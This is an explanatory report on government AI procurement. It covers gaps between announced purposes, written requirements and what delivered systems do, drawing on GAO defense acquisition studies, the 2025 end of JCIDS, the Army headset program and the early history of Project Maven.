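# Stated purposes and actual requirements in government AI procurement

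## What are the stated purpose, the requirement and the deployed capability?

Government AI procurement is the purchase by public bodies of artificial intelligence systems, or access to them, from outside suppliers. Police forces buy face-recognition software, welfare offices buy tools that sort applications, armies buy programs that find vehicles in aerial video, and offices of every kind now buy subscriptions to general chatbots. Abbasi, Mikkonen and colleagues (2026) observe in *Human-AI Interaction Requirements in Public Sector Procurements* that public organizations rely mainly on procurement to define what a system must do and to govern its supplier.

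The stated purpose of a system is what a government tells the public, legislators or regulators it is for. A requirement is a capability or property that officials write into a purchasing document, called the requirements document, as something the system must have. The deployed capability is what the delivered system can do, given its settings and the data it can access, whether or not anyone uses it that way. Different people produce these, sometimes years apart and for different readers. They may agree, and when they do not, the reason may be anything from concealment to text badly copied from a brochure.

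### The paper trail of one purchase

A hypothetical city wants safer junctions. The mayor announces that 60 cameras will count traffic and adjust the signals, and asks the council for the money. The transport department writes a short case for the purchase. After a committee approves it, the department writes a statement of work listing what the cameras must do. The purchasing office attaches that list to a request for proposals, the public invitation to bid. A vendor wins and signs a contract. Over the next two years, the city and the vendor sign several changes to it, called contract modifications. Engineers test the cameras and accept them, and operators start work.

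A federal or military purchase in the United States runs in roughly the same order, with heavier paper.

| Stage | What records it | Who writes it | Does the public normally see it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Public justification | Press release, budget request, testimony | Political leaders, press and budget offices | Yes, apart from classified budget lines |
| Approved need | Needs statement; in the military, a capability document | The office that wants the system; senior officials approve it | Rarely |
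| Requirements | Statement of work, performance work statement or specification | The requesting office, sometimes with the vendor | Often, as an attachment to an open solicitation |
| Solicitation | Request for proposals | The contracting office | Yes, in an open competition |
| Contract | Signed agreement and attachments | The contracting officer and the vendor | A database entry, yes; the full text usually only on request |
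| Modifications | Numbered changes, such as P00003 | The same two parties | As for the contract |
| Acceptance | Test report or signed acceptance form | The requesting office; sometimes the vendor runs the test | Rarely |
| Daily use | Audit logs, settings, user guides | Software, administrators and users | Almost never |

The public sees the top of this table best, and the system as people use it sits at the bottom.

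The requirements document deserves the closest look because it turns a purpose into obligations and is often written by people who don't specialize in writing one. *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence to Streamline and Automate Procurement Requirements Documents* (Desjarlais, Tigner and King, 2024) reports that contracting offices across the US Department of Defense receive substandard requirements documents from the organizations they support. Desjarlais, Tigner and King drew on their own experience of Air Force and Army purchasing and studied purchases under $250,000, so the paper documents a common complaint but doesn't measure how often the problem occurs. Defining AI is a further difficulty. In *A Snapshot of Artificial Intelligence Procurement Challenges* (Autio, Cummings and colleagues, 2023), officials say that without settled definitions of AI they struggle to draft contract language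 that captures what a product can do. That study, which Google Cloud paid for, rests on interviews with 11 state and federal officials and workshops with 25 more. Still, an office that cannot describe the product it is buying may rely on the vendor's description.

Federal rules are also moving toward looser descriptions of what agencies need. The government is rewriting the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the main rulebook for federal purchasing. *FAR Part 11*, a summary by the law firm Thompson Hine, covers the rewritten part on describing agency needs, which puts more weight on performance-based requirements and discourages overly prescriptive specifications. A performance-based requirement sets a result, such as shorter queues at a junction, and leaves the method to the vendor. Agencies have been working with interim text. The first batch of formal proposed rules came out in June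 2026 (Wakeman, 2026, *Federal acquisition overhaul moves from plan to proposed rules*). *FAR Council Issues Second Round of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules*, by the law firm Wiley, analyzes a later round covering 16 parts. Officials who specify only the result may well get a better product, but they also leave less of a written record of what else the product can do.

### Information requests and other transaction agreements

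Outsiders can get some of the hidden rows through a freedom-of-information request. Under the US Freedom of Information Act, anyone may ask a federal agency for its records, and the agency must release them unless an exemption applies, such as those for classified material, confidential business information and internal deliberation. The law gives agencies 20 working days to answer, but requests for contracts often take far longer, and agencies may black out technical passages. States and cities have their own public-records laws.

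Other transaction agreements are less transparent. They are legally binding deals that are not standard procurement contracts, grants or cooperative agreements. The FAR and many standard contract terms do not automatically apply to them, though fiscal law and the Procurement Integrity Act do, according to the *Contracting Cone*, the Defense Acquisition University's guide to contract types. Congress created the authority so that the Pentagon could work with companies that avoid ordinary government contracts, and the Pentagon uses it mostly for prototypes. Pentagon spending through these agreements rose from $1.8 billion in fiscal 2016 to over $18 billion in fiscal 2024, according to *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025) by the Government Accountability Office, the audit arm of Congress. In March 2025 the Secretary of Defense made them the default for programs on the department's software pathway,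 where much military AI belongs.

These agreements change who writes the requirement and who can read it. Pentagon officials told GAO that they valued being able to develop the statement of work with the contractor, so the vendor helps define what it must deliver. About half of the prototype money from 2021 to 2024 went through consortia, membership groups whose managers send requests for proposals to members on the government's behalf. These requests need not reach the general public. GAO had earlier found that the agreements risk reducing accountability and transparency.

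Section 4021 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code exempts certain papers from information requests for five years after the Defense Department receives them. These are proposals and their supporting documents, and business plans and technical information that a company submits in confidence. The exemption extends to prototype projects because section 4022, as reproduced in PolicyRisk's *Title 10, Armed Forces*, authorizes them "under the authority of section 4021". The signed agreement is not on the list of exempt papers, so a requester may obtain it, subject to the ordinary exemptions, and still be unable to see the proposal that shaped it. DAU instructs officials to put a 9 in the ninth position of the award number, so anyone holding a prototype agreement can recognize it as one.

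### Four kinds of gap

The accounts can come apart in four ways, which differ in when the difference arises and in which records reveal it.

1. Wide from the start: the requirement is wider than the stated purpose on the day officials issue it.
2. Changed during the contract: the requirement matched the stated purpose at first, and the parties later altered it.
3. Changed in use: the system arrives as described, and people then put it to other uses.
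4. Short of the announcement: the system cannot do what officials told the public it would do.

Suppose the mayor spoke only of counting traffic and timing signals, but the request for proposals also requires number-plate reading, 30 days of searchable video and a link to the police records system. That mismatch is gap 1. A requirement the mayor never mentioned can still serve the stated purpose, as weatherproof housings do, because the signals would soon fail without them. The test is whether removing a requirement would harm the stated purpose. The signals would work just as well without plate reading, so it must serve some other purpose. Gap 1 is impossible to find if the stated purpose is vague enough. If the mayor had promised "public safety", nothing in the document would look excessive.

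Now suppose the city first asked for counting alone. Eight months in, the police offer to share the cost, and the city and the vendor sign a third modification that adds plate reading. The poles end up with the same equipment, but this is gap 2. The council members who voted for the original purchase may never have read the modification. Adding or changing requirements between approval and delivery is usually called requirements creep, a familiar complaint about weapons programs.

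Gap 3 does not appear in the purchasing file. The cameras store video so that engineers can check counting errors. Detectives then get accounts to look for stolen cars, and later somebody searches for vehicles parked near a demonstration. The statement of work stays the same, so only a witness or the audit log, which automatically records who searched for what, could show these new uses.

Gap 4 would arise if the mayor had also promised that the cameras would spot slow pedestrians and hold the light for them, but the engineers' acceptance test only counted cars on a bright weekday, and the software missed most people on foot after dark. The Army's augmented-reality headset, for which Microsoft received a production agreement worth up to $21.9 billion, is a real purchase with some of these features. GAO reports hardware and software problems, delays, a reduction in the program's scale and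 a plan to open the next version to competition. It does not, however, compare the headset's performance with each of the Army's public promises.

One purchase can contain several of these gaps. The dates on the documents usually show whether a gap existed from the start. Motive is harder to establish, because a drafter who copied a brochure and one who wanted to hide a police tool can write the same request for proposals.

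### Why function creep is more than a change of use

Much of the writing on surveillance calls gap 3 "function creep", meaning that a system in use comes to serve purposes other than the ones it was introduced for. The legal scholar Bert-Jaap Koops (2021) found in *The concept of function creep* that hundreds of publications a year used the term as a criticism but that nobody had analyzed it. New uses alone don't explain the criticism, since people also welcome them as innovation. Koops reserves the term for changes in a data-processing system's "proper activity" that are "imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable".

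The definition requires the change to affect the system's proper activity, meaning what it is there to do, so a sharper lens on the same camera would not qualify. The change must also be transformative, making the system a different kind of thing even though each step looks like a little more of the same. Finally, it must be imperceptible, meaning that people do not recognize it as a transformation. This makes the change contestable, because it called for a discussion that did not take place. Koops distinguishes creep from innovation on this basis, since the concern is both the change itself and the failure to acknowledge it as transformative.

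If the council debates police searches in public and votes for them, the use of the cameras has changed, but this is not function creep in Koops's sense. It is function creep if detectives instead move from stolen cars to witnesses to demonstrators, with each step resembling the last. Koops also argues that people who use the term are asserting that an apparently linear change is a change in kind, and asking for a debate about it. To support that claim, a critic needs evidence of what officials acknowledged, such as minutes, notices and votes, as well as evidence of use.

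Nobody has to plan any of this. Bøge and Lauritsen, in *Reassembling surveillance creep*, describe an account by Dahl and Sætnan in which creep happens partly because users are creative. *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* (2026) proposes the term "drift" for a directional change in a system whose official purpose stays the same. If engineers slowly retune the signals to favor drivers over pedestrians, the cameras still manage traffic, and a check that compared only purposes would miss the change.

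In an essay for the AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the social effects of AI, Arif Kornweitz argues that creep is not an exception, because algorithmic systems are built for repurposing, and that whoever has the power to define the "proper" use decides which deviations count. He adds that the mere possibility of a use can do harm. When the UN's World Food Programme announced a partnership with the data-analytics company Palantir, Red Crescent workers in Syria feared that the Assad government would treat them as sources for American agencies, although the programme said that Palantir had no access to its database of aid recipients. This case is a good reason to distinguish deployed capability from use.

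Kornweitz's larger objection applies only partly to procurement, because someone has usually written down a purpose. An outsider can hold officials to that text without believing that it describes the right use. But if the text is broad enough to cover any use, his objection holds, because there is no baseline from which a new use could depart.

### Verification and validation

Engineers verify a finished system by checking whether the supplier built it to specification, and validate it by checking whether it meets the need behind the purchase. Abbasi and colleagues propose that officials make a principle such as human oversight checkable by turning it into a requirement, and then turning the requirement into a contract clause with a test. In their example, a clause for a case-handling system requires that a human operator be able to override every AI recommendation and that the system log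 both the recommendation and the final decision. Representative users work through test scenarios before the buyer accepts the product. The paper leaves trials of this scheme on real purchases for later work.

Verification checks a system against its specification, so it cannot detect gap 1. A camera that reads plates passes if the specification required it to. If the specification left out pedestrians at night, a camera that misses them also passes, and only validation, which checks whether the crossings are safer, would reveal gap 4. Gap 3 opens after both checks are finished.

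In arms control and AI governance, verification has a wider sense, which this report uses from here on. It means checking a declaration against evidence that the declaring body does not control alone. The check tests the government's claim, and the product matters as evidence for or against it. It also matters who does the checking, because the transport department's engineers can verify the cameras in the engineering sense, but their signed report is still the city's own account of itself. An outside auditor who gets the search logs directly from the vendor has evidence the city did not produce. A claim about use can become false at any time, so one check at delivery cannot settle it.

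### When one model serves many purposes

These distinctions work best for a system with one job. With a general-purpose model, such as the language model behind a chatbot, the user chooses the task. The same model can summarize objections to a building permit and rank residents for a fraud investigation. A buyer can specify the number of accounts, the security standard, the price and the hours of service without specifying a purpose.

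Each of the four gaps becomes harder to identify. Almost any requirement for "a general AI assistant" is wider than the single use that officials mention in a press release, so gap 1 is almost always present and reveals little about intent. Gap 2 can open without a contract amendment. Abbasi and colleagues point out that AI systems may change their behavior through learning, shifting data or model updates, and they advise buyers to require approval for updates. Without such a clause, the vendor can replace the model under the same contract. A new prompt is enough to open gap 3. Gap 4 is harder to identify because a test needs a list of tasks, and the selling point of a general-purpose model is that buyers don't have to write one.

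Such a system is narrowed by the databases that administrators connect, the accounts they issue, the standing instructions they load, the requests that the vendor has trained the model to decline, and any purpose limit in the contract. Two agencies can buy the same model on the same terms and end up with very different deployed capabilities, and someone reading the two contracts could not see the difference.

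*Update Opacity* (2026) describes how the EU's AI Act uses a system's original assessment as a baseline for judging later changes. A change goes beyond that baseline and brings new duties if it alters the system's intended purpose, or if it affects compliance with the rules for high-risk systems in a way the assessment did not foresee. This method works only if the intended purpose is specific enough to exclude some uses. If a city bought an assistant "for municipal work", ranking residents for fraud investigation would arguably still fall within that purpose.

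## What does defense research show about the gap between requirements and what is built?

The US military should be the easiest place to find a baseline for comparing requirements with what is built. For two decades, before full development of a major weapon could start, officers normally had to write down which gap it would fill and what it had to do. GAO has spent about as long checking programs against their approved plans. Most of these weapons are ships, aircraft and vehicles, and GAO reviewed AI purchases separately in 2026. The older studies are still relevant to AI because they show how well an approved requirement predicts what is delivered.

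### From one gap to 50,000 requirements

From 2003 to 2025 the Pentagon set requirements through the Joint Capabilities Integration and Development System (JCIDS). According to GAO's *Weapon System Requirements* (2016), a sponsor, usually a military service, began with an Initial Capabilities Document, which described something the forces could not do, the risk of leaving that gap open, and one or more preferred solutions. After analysts compared the options, the sponsor drafted a Capability Development Document, which set top-level requirements for the chosen system. The most critical were marked as key performance parameters, such as the distance an aircraft must be able to fly. The Joint Requirements Oversight Council, made up of the services' vice chiefs and chaired by the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, reviewed the result. With joint approval, a cost estimate and a test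 plan, the program could go to Milestone B, the decision that formally starts development.

Engineers then translate the top-level requirements into a performance specification, a preliminary design and a design for each component. A required range, for example, helps determine the size of the fuel tank. The number of requirements grows enormously in the process. The Army's Future Combat System, a plan to equip whole brigades with linked vehicles and sensors, entered development with 7 key performance parameters. Those 7 never changed, but the program had derived over 50,000 lower-level requirements from them by the time the Pentagon began canceling it in 2009, after six years and $18 billion. The F-35 fighter has 9 key parameters and about 3,600 specifications.

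This chain starts with the document describing the gap, which is the closest thing to a statement of purpose, and ends with the 50,000 requirements, which come closest to determining what the finished system can do.

### Did the requirements creep?

For GAO's *Defense Acquisition Process* (2015), auditors interviewed 12 current and former service chiefs and vice chiefs in the second half of 2014. Most complained that acquisition staff added to or changed approved requirements after they handed them over, and that the overruns then surprised the chiefs. One described an aircraft program whose officials had invented a lower-level requirement that met no approved military need. Several blamed turnover among program managers, who left every two or three years.

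GAO looked for increases in key performance parameters across all 78 major defense programs then under way, using their annual reports to Congress from 2009 to 2013. Only 5 programs had raised a parameter. Two versions of the Apache helicopter gained a radio waveform that users wanted, a destroyer gained missile-defense technology, a drone helicopter had to operate from more classes of ship, and a submarine gained strike capability. Development costs had risen by over 20% in 17 programs, 13 of which reported no increase in a key performance parameter. The Reaper drone's estimated development cost more than doubled, though its key requirements did not change.

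GAO concluded that most of what looked like requirements creep arose because programs started before anyone had worked out what their approved requirements implied. The costs became clear only when engineers did that work. GAO sent a summary of this conclusion to seven service chiefs, and all five who replied agreed. One chief called the problem "cost creep" rather than requirements creep.

The finding about top-level requirements is well supported, though it rests on unclassified parameters that the programs themselves reported. GAO has weaker support for its further claim that growth at the lower levels defines existing requirements rather than adding new ones. Between 2009 and 2013, one family of Army radios went through 11,573 software changes and the Littoral Combat Ship went through 487 design or configuration changes, with no increase in either program's high-level requirements. GAO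 did not separate changes that filled in details implied by the approved requirements from changes that added features somebody wanted. The unneeded aircraft requirement shows that the second kind exists. The distinction is very important for software, because a new data feed or search function can change what a system is for without changing any top-level parameter.

In its 2016 study, GAO examined whether programs that did more engineering early had better results. It selected nine programs and compared how much detailed engineering each had done before development with how its budget and schedule had changed by December 2015.

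| Program | Engineering before development | Change in development cost | Delay in months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| KC-46 refueling tanker | Detailed | −12% | 14 |
| Joint Light Tactical Vehicle | Detailed | −6% | 19 |
| Small Diameter Bomb I | Detailed | −4% | 1 early |
| Paladin howitzer upgrade | Some | +5% | 2 |
| P-8A patrol aircraft | Some | +14% | 4 |
| GPS III satellites | Some | +20% | Not calculated |
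| CH-53K helicopter | Little | +51% | 51 |
| F-35 fighter | Little | +60% | 62 |
| Integrated Air and Missile Defense | Little | +62% | 22 |

The pattern is striking, but nine hand-picked programs aren't enough to establish a cause. The three at the bottom also had the hardest requirements, so the effects of difficulty and neglect are hard to separate. Much of the tanker's saving came from a fixed-price contract, under which Boeing pays costs above a ceiling, and from an early estimate that allowed for more engineering changes than the program needed. Program officials attributed the truck's delay largely to bid protests and extra training time.

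The Paladin row leaves out the program's early requirements creep. In 2007 the Army planned a minor upgrade to an existing howitzer, with a new fire-control system and power pack. By 2011 it had raised the protection requirements, on Pentagon orders, and added a cannon left over from the Future Combat System. GAO says these changes amounted to a new design. The program still appears to have stayed close to plan because its two-month delay is measured from the start of formal development in June 2011, after the additions. The cost baseline apparently dates from the same point. A study that measures from the latest approved plan will miss whatever officials changed before they approved it.

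In response to this work, the Pentagon revised its main acquisition policy in 2017 so that a service's chief must agree to the trade-offs among cost, schedule and performance before development begins. GAO closed both of its 2015 recommendations as implemented. GAO had also asked Congress to require a report on each program's engineering status with the budget request, and as of February 2026 it still listed that suggestion as open. Delivery has not sped up. The average major program now expects to take over 12 years to field a first capability, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026), up from 11 years in GAO's count two years earlier and 8 before that.

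### Do sponsors overpromise to win money?

A common explanation for this gap is that the budget process rewards optimism. Every program competes with others for funds, and the Pentagon has to make long-range commitments before anyone knows what a weapon will take to build. A sponsor who admits doubts risks losing money to one who doesn't. By the time the doubts prove right, the people who made the promises have moved to other jobs, and canceling would waste what the government has already spent.

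GAO largely accepts this account. In 2015 it wrote that early estimates reflect pressure to be overly optimistic, and that incentives favor putting off gathering knowledge that might endanger funding. GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2026) repeats the criticism more harshly, saying that officials hurry to sign large contracts and commit the money so that another program doesn't take it, and that they measure success by spending.

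If the argument is right, estimates should err mostly in one direction, and they do. In 2016 the Pentagon's major programs together had cost 48% more than their first full estimates and were running almost 30 months late on average. But honest sponsors could produce the same pattern. Even if every office estimates in good faith, some estimates will be too high and others too low, and leaders who fund the proposals that look like the best value will tend to pick the underestimates. Overruns alone therefore cannot show whether sponsors exaggerated.

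The timing of engineering reviews is better evidence. A preliminary design review assesses whether a program's design can meet the requirement within its budget. Of 38 programs that GAO examined in 2013, 27 held or planned to hold the review after development began, on average about two years later. Officials had long known that an earlier review would expose problems sooner. The delay fits the incentive explanation well, but haste could also explain it.

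However, three of the nine programs in the 2016 study came in under their estimates while working under the same budget system, so the incentive can be resisted. Service chiefs were closely involved in the Littoral Combat Ship and the Future Combat System, regarded both programs as vital and urgent, and pushed them into development with ill-defined requirements. They seem to have acted more from conviction than from salesmanship, and this did as much damage.

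When sponsors overpromise, the likely result is a finished system that cannot do what they announced. Overpromising gives less reason to expect a hidden second purpose, though it could lead to one. Chiefs told GAO that too many offices inside the department could influence a program, and each office that gets its own need written into the requirement also supports the program at budget time. A sponsor short of votes therefore has a motive to widen the requirement beyond the original mission, but GAO did not test whether this happens.

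### The complaint against rigid requirements

Other critics object that an approved requirement is too binding, because it commits everyone to a design for an enemy and a technology that will have changed by delivery. Defense analysts Patt (Hudson Institute) and Greenwalt (American Enterprise Institute) calculated that JCIDS, the Pentagon's requirements process, took more than 800 days to validate a requirement, before any development began. Critics also complained that the process gave the troops who would use the equipment little say in defining it.

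The service chiefs described the rigidity of requirements. One recalled a combat vehicle that fell slightly short of its required speed. Instead of asking for relief from the requirement, the program manager asked for more money so the contractor could redesign the engine. GAO spent years urging firm requirements, but it now also warns that a weapon can meet every technical parameter and still be useless if the threat has changed.

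GAO recommends that the Pentagon follow leading companies, which build the smallest product that customers will value, release it, and improve it in cycles. The Pentagon's traditional approach is to fully fund a predefined set of performance requirements at the start. Officials interviewed for GAO's *DOD Acquisition Reform* (2024) said the department's faster purchasing routes made it easier to reorder requirements in response to user feedback.

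This position is less of a reversal than it seems. GAO wants engineering done early so that officials know what they are committing to, and it wants them to commit to less at a time. Both aims fit a short, firm list of needs better than they fit the view that any written requirement is an obstacle. A firm list also makes it easier to check declared purposes. If officials revise the requirement every few months, even for good reasons, an outsider needs every version and the reasons for each change to tell an improvement from a change of mission.

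### The order that ended the old system

The Pentagon adopted the critics' view on August 20, 2025, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered an end to JCIDS (Breaking Defense, *Pentagon terminating JCIDS process as part of larger acquisition reform*). On November 7, the department, under its newer name, issued a version of the order with the same title and matching provisions, the Office of the Secretary of War's *Reforming the Joint Requirements Process to Accelerate Fielding of Warfighting Capabilities* (2025).

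Under the order, each service approves its own requirements. The joint council stops validating them except where the law requires it, and instead ranks the forces' "Key Operational Problems" each year. A new Requirements and Resourcing Alignment Board, led by the deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs, takes the top problems and recommends which programs to start, change or stop. A Mission Engineering and Integration Activity brings in companies early and runs experiments on those problems. The Joint Acceleration Reserve funds solutions that work, starting with the 2027 budget. The few documents that still need joint validation get a decision within 15 days, after one round of comments.

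Most of the former officials quoted by Breaking Defense were pleased. Frank Kendall, a former Air Force secretary, said of the old council that "they never met a military service requirement they didn't like". If he is right, the joint review added delay without catching much. An unnamed senior service official disagreed, calling the review an important gate for rigor and asking, "Are we moving faster in the right direction?" The official's example was the Army's rush to buy small drones, which may not suit commanders who have to cover the distances of the Pacific.

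It is too early to tell. In June 2026, GAO could not yet see tangible results from the changes and planned a separate evaluation for the fall.

The reform also changes which written records will exist. The services will still write requirements, and under the order they must share approved requirements and program data with the Joint Staff and two Pentagon offices. The ranked list of problems and the board's recommendations will also be written records. Companies will receive a "suitable version" of each problem. The order does not require anyone to publish any of this material.

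The statement of purpose also gets broader. Inside Government Contracts, a law firm's blog, lists contested logistics, missile defense and drone swarms as examples of problems the council might rank. Almost any sensor, drone or planning tool could be said to address one of these, whereas a capability document tied a purpose to one system. The services' own documents may still do this, but the order also calls for them to give acquisition staff more freedom to trade performance for speed or lower cost, and it does not specify where they should record those tradeoffs.

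GAO was able to count how often key parameters changed because programs reported them every year in a common form. If each service now defines and revises requirements in its own way, requirements creep will be harder to study.

### Nearly 10,000 headsets in storage

The Army's augmented-reality headset, the Integrated Visual Augmentation System, is an early example of a program with looser requirements. The Army wanted one device on which soldiers could fight, rehearse and train. From 2018 it developed three versions through the "middle tier of acquisition", a faster route that exempts programs from the joint council's procedures, known as JCIDS. Those procedures therefore did not cause the problems that followed.

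When the fielding effort ended in December 2025, the Army had nearly 10,000 units of versions 1.0 and 1.1, none of which it will issue to troops. In an Army evaluation, soldiers found them hard to wear and no better than the equipment they already had. Version 1.2 was supposed to fix the discomfort and poor low-light performance but did not do so adequately, so the Army won't produce it either. The Army will use about 400 units of it to help design a successor, Soldier Borne Mission Command. The contract moved from Microsoft to Anduril, a defense technology company, in April 2025. GAO puts the program's estimated cost at $1.8 billion.

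Eric Felt, a former Air Force acquisition official, told Breaking Defense that the most successful recent programs had all been exempt from JCIDS. The headset was exempt too. But the fast route appears to have its own weakness. According to GAO, 18 of 40 programs that entered it between 2018 and 2025 did so with immature technology.

Two entries in GAO's 2026 assessment should worry anyone who relies on program reporting. The Army reported that the headset's software had made 100% of its progress toward current requirements. GAO also credited the program with collecting user feedback from the beginning, but faulted it for failing to build that feedback into the design. Both entries may be accurate, because the software could meet its specification and the program could hold its feedback sessions while soldiers still did not want the headset.

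The feedback problem extends beyond this program. Most programs told GAO that they incorporate user feedback, but few have an agreement with users on how to do so. In the older system, the people writing requirements were also somewhat removed from the people fighting. One chief said in 2015 that requirements officers relied too heavily on acquisition staff and contractors to work out what was needed. A vendor's engineers or headquarters staff may sincerely try to represent soldiers' needs and still get them wrong, and the mistake goes unnoticed until soldiers wear the equipment.

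The Army told GAO that the headset's successor builds on the original's lessons and demonstrated capabilities, and that its modular design makes later additions easier. Even if that proves true, the stored units would still count as a failure to deliver what the Army had said it was buying.

### Operational testing, the existing check

The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation assesses whether weapons work for the people who use them. Congress created the position in 1983 after complaints that the military services were evaluating their own purchases. In operational testing, ordinary troops use a system under realistic conditions. The director approves the test plans of major programs and reports to the secretary of defense and Congress on whether the testing was adequate and whether the system is effective and suitable for combat. By law, a major program normally cannot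 go beyond a limited first run of production until the director has reported. The office also publishes an unclassified annual report.

Of all the checks in the US system, this one comes closest to validation by someone outside the program. GAO's 2026 assessment has an example of it working. The Army had changed its plans for part of the operational assessment of a launcher for shooting down cruise missiles and drones. The test office objected that the result might not represent real conditions, and by November 2025 the program had gone back to the original test conditions.

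Soldiers gave version 1.0 of the headset poor marks in operational testing, but the Army still built version 1.1 without operationally testing it. It also did not carry out the assessment it had planned for version 1.2.

Timing also limits operational testing as a check on whether ships meet their requirements. The Navy's newest class of aircraft carrier will not finish its initial operational testing until 2028, over ten years after the first ship arrived. The three Zumwalt destroyers show that a change of mission can make it hard to judge a ship against its original purpose. The Navy planned them mainly to attack targets on land, then made striking other ships their primary mission and decided to fit them with hypersonic missiles. The program has put its report on completing initial testing on hold until officials agree on an updated test plan.

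In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office cut to 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior executive, roughly half its previous government staff, saying that some of its functions were redundant and not required by law. Its legal duties stayed the same. As of March 2026, according to GAO, the Pentagon's research and engineering chief planned to rewrite weapons-testing policy with the director by the end of the year. GAO wants the new rules to require a process for continuing user feedback in every test plan. The smaller office can still sign reports, but it is unclear whether it can send people to watch enough tests to object in time, as it did over the launcher, especially when software changes every few weeks.

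### What these studies leave out

Nearly all of this research compares programs with their own approved plans on cost, schedule and performance. GAO has good reasons to do this, because approved requirements are dated and signed, and programs report against them every year. Public promises are spread across speeches, budget requests and press releases, and were not written to be measured.

A program could therefore pass all of these audits with a purpose the public never heard about. GAO's tables would record a success as long as it finished on time and within budget. Even when a change of mission is public knowledge, as with the Zumwalt destroyers, GAO's assessment mentions it in the description of the ship, while the analysis covers cost, delays and test plans. Operational testers consider the military need as well as the specification, but they don't compare that need with officials' public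 statements.

Defense research indicates that top-level requirements seldom change after approval, that the detailed requirements that determine what gets built often come later, and that programs regularly deliver less than their sponsors announced. It contains almost no data on how often officials' public descriptions were wrong at the time they gave them. Measuring that requires comparing public statements with requirements documents one program at a time, which outsiders have been able to attempt for Project Maven, the Pentagon's effort to use AI on drone video.

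## How did Project Maven go from sorting drone video to supporting strikes?

In April 2017 the Pentagon set up Project Maven to have software search drone footage for people, vehicles and other objects. By February 2026, when the United States went to war with Iran, the project's main product, the Maven Smart System, let an officer go from a detected object to a strike order on one screen. The founding memo is public, so outsiders can compare what officials first authorized with what they told the public and what the system became.

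### Three descriptions from 2017 and 2018

Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, created the project in the Department of Defense's *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017). In July 2017 the department published remarks by the project's chief, Marine Colonel Drew Cukor, in *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year's End*. In March 2018, after the press revealed that Google was a supplier, *Defense Department Is Using Google's AI Tech to Help With Drone Surveillance* (Vanian, 2018) reported a Google spokesperson's statement to Fortune.

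| | Work's memo, April 2017 | Cukor's public account, July 2017 | Google's statement, March 2018 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aim | Turn the military's data into "actionable intelligence and insights at speed" | Let one analyst do two or three times as much work | Flag images for human review |
| Immediate work | Detect and classify objects in drone video, for the campaign against ISIS | Find 38 classes of object | Recognize objects in unclassified images |
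| Later work | "Other defense intelligence mission areas" | Not described | Not described |
| Stated limit | None | AI will not select targets in combat "any time soon" | "Non-offensive uses only" |

The memo is a charter rather than a requirements document, but its scope was already much wider than the public account. In it, Work called drone video the team's "first task". Once that succeeded, the team was to put similar technology into other intelligence work, and it was also to take over the defense intelligence agencies' existing AI initiatives. The team needed no new permission to move on to satellite photographs or captured documents.

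The mandate covered only intelligence, though, and Work put the undersecretary for intelligence in charge. He wrote nothing about choosing a weapon, assigning an aircraft or sending an order. He expected the project to "enhance military decision-making", which somebody could stretch to cover strikes, but he listed this as a benefit of better video analysis.

The memo was publicly available. Breaking Defense's *DSD Work Unleashes AI on Intel Data* (2017) included a copy and described drone video as the "first project". The department's July article quoted Work on the need for AI but left out the plan for other missions, so someone who read only that article would have learned only about the drone video work.

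Google's spokesperson was describing only Google's part of the project. "Non-offensive" is a fair description of software that marks a truck in a video, since the software doesn't attack anything, but it is much less informative about what happens to the truck. An analyst who confirms the mark may pass it to someone planning a raid, and Google would probably never find out.

### Google leaves and Palantir arrives

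More than 3,000 Google employees signed a letter of protest in 2018, and several engineers resigned, according to *AI at war* (Pigman, 2026). Google chose not to renew the contract and published principles ruling out work on weapons. Much of what outsiders know about this period comes from the journalist Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, reviewed in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026). Google's algorithms supported operations in Afghanistan until the contract ended in 2019. The Maven team then kept using them, with another company maintaining them, until Apple bought that company in early 2020 and stopped the work. It is hard to see how Google could have enforced "non-offensive uses only" by then, whatever the phrase meant inside the company.

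The team met its deadline by deploying algorithms in Somalia at the end of 2017, but the special operators there found them useless and disconnected them. Even after a contractor helped improve the models, more than half of their detections were wrong.

Users at first saw Maven's detections in whatever program they already used to watch drone video. In 2018 Cukor began working with several organizations, including Palantir, on a dedicated platform that would show the video, the detections and other data together. Palantir's prototype largely won out and became the Maven Smart System. (Pigman dates Palantir's arrival to 2024, but that is when it won a large contract for the system.) The move to a dedicated platform was probably the most important change, because a platform that displays intelligence can also let users act on it.

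Officials did report Maven's wider scope to Congress. For fiscal 2020 they asked for $221 million. The Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2019) lists captured enemy material, acoustic intelligence and infrared sensors among Maven's subjects. It also mentions rival powers as well as ISIS, "automatic target recognition", and increasing lethality by helping commanders decide faster. In the *Exhibit R-2* for the next budget (2020), officials asked for $250 million and explained that they were adapting tools built for counterinsurgency to find tanks, artillery and missile launchers.

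The Army's 18th Airborne Corps began testing the platform for targeting in 2020. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the corps used it to send Ukrainian forces "points of interest", a euphemism for possible targets, sending as many as 267 in a day. In May 2024 the Pentagon signed a five-year contract with Palantir worth up to $480 million, initially covering five combatant commands, the headquarters that run operations in a region or a field such as transport. A year later it raised the ceiling to nearly $1.3 billion, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD components face 'aggressive' timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026). A ceiling is the most the government may order, so neither figure shows what it spent. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) reported that every combatant command was using the system by March 2026.

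### Was Maven made permanent?

On March 9, 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered officials to make the Maven Smart System a program of record by the end of September, which would give it its own line in the defense budget and a place in the Pentagon's five-year spending plan. Feinberg wanted AI-enabled decision-making to be "the cornerstone" of the Pentagon's plan to link all its sensors, weapons and commanders, according to DefenseScoop's *Feinberg's new Maven directive* (2026). He moved oversight from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyzes imagery, to the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office. Part of Maven had already become a program of record at the imagery agency in 2023, according to Palantir.

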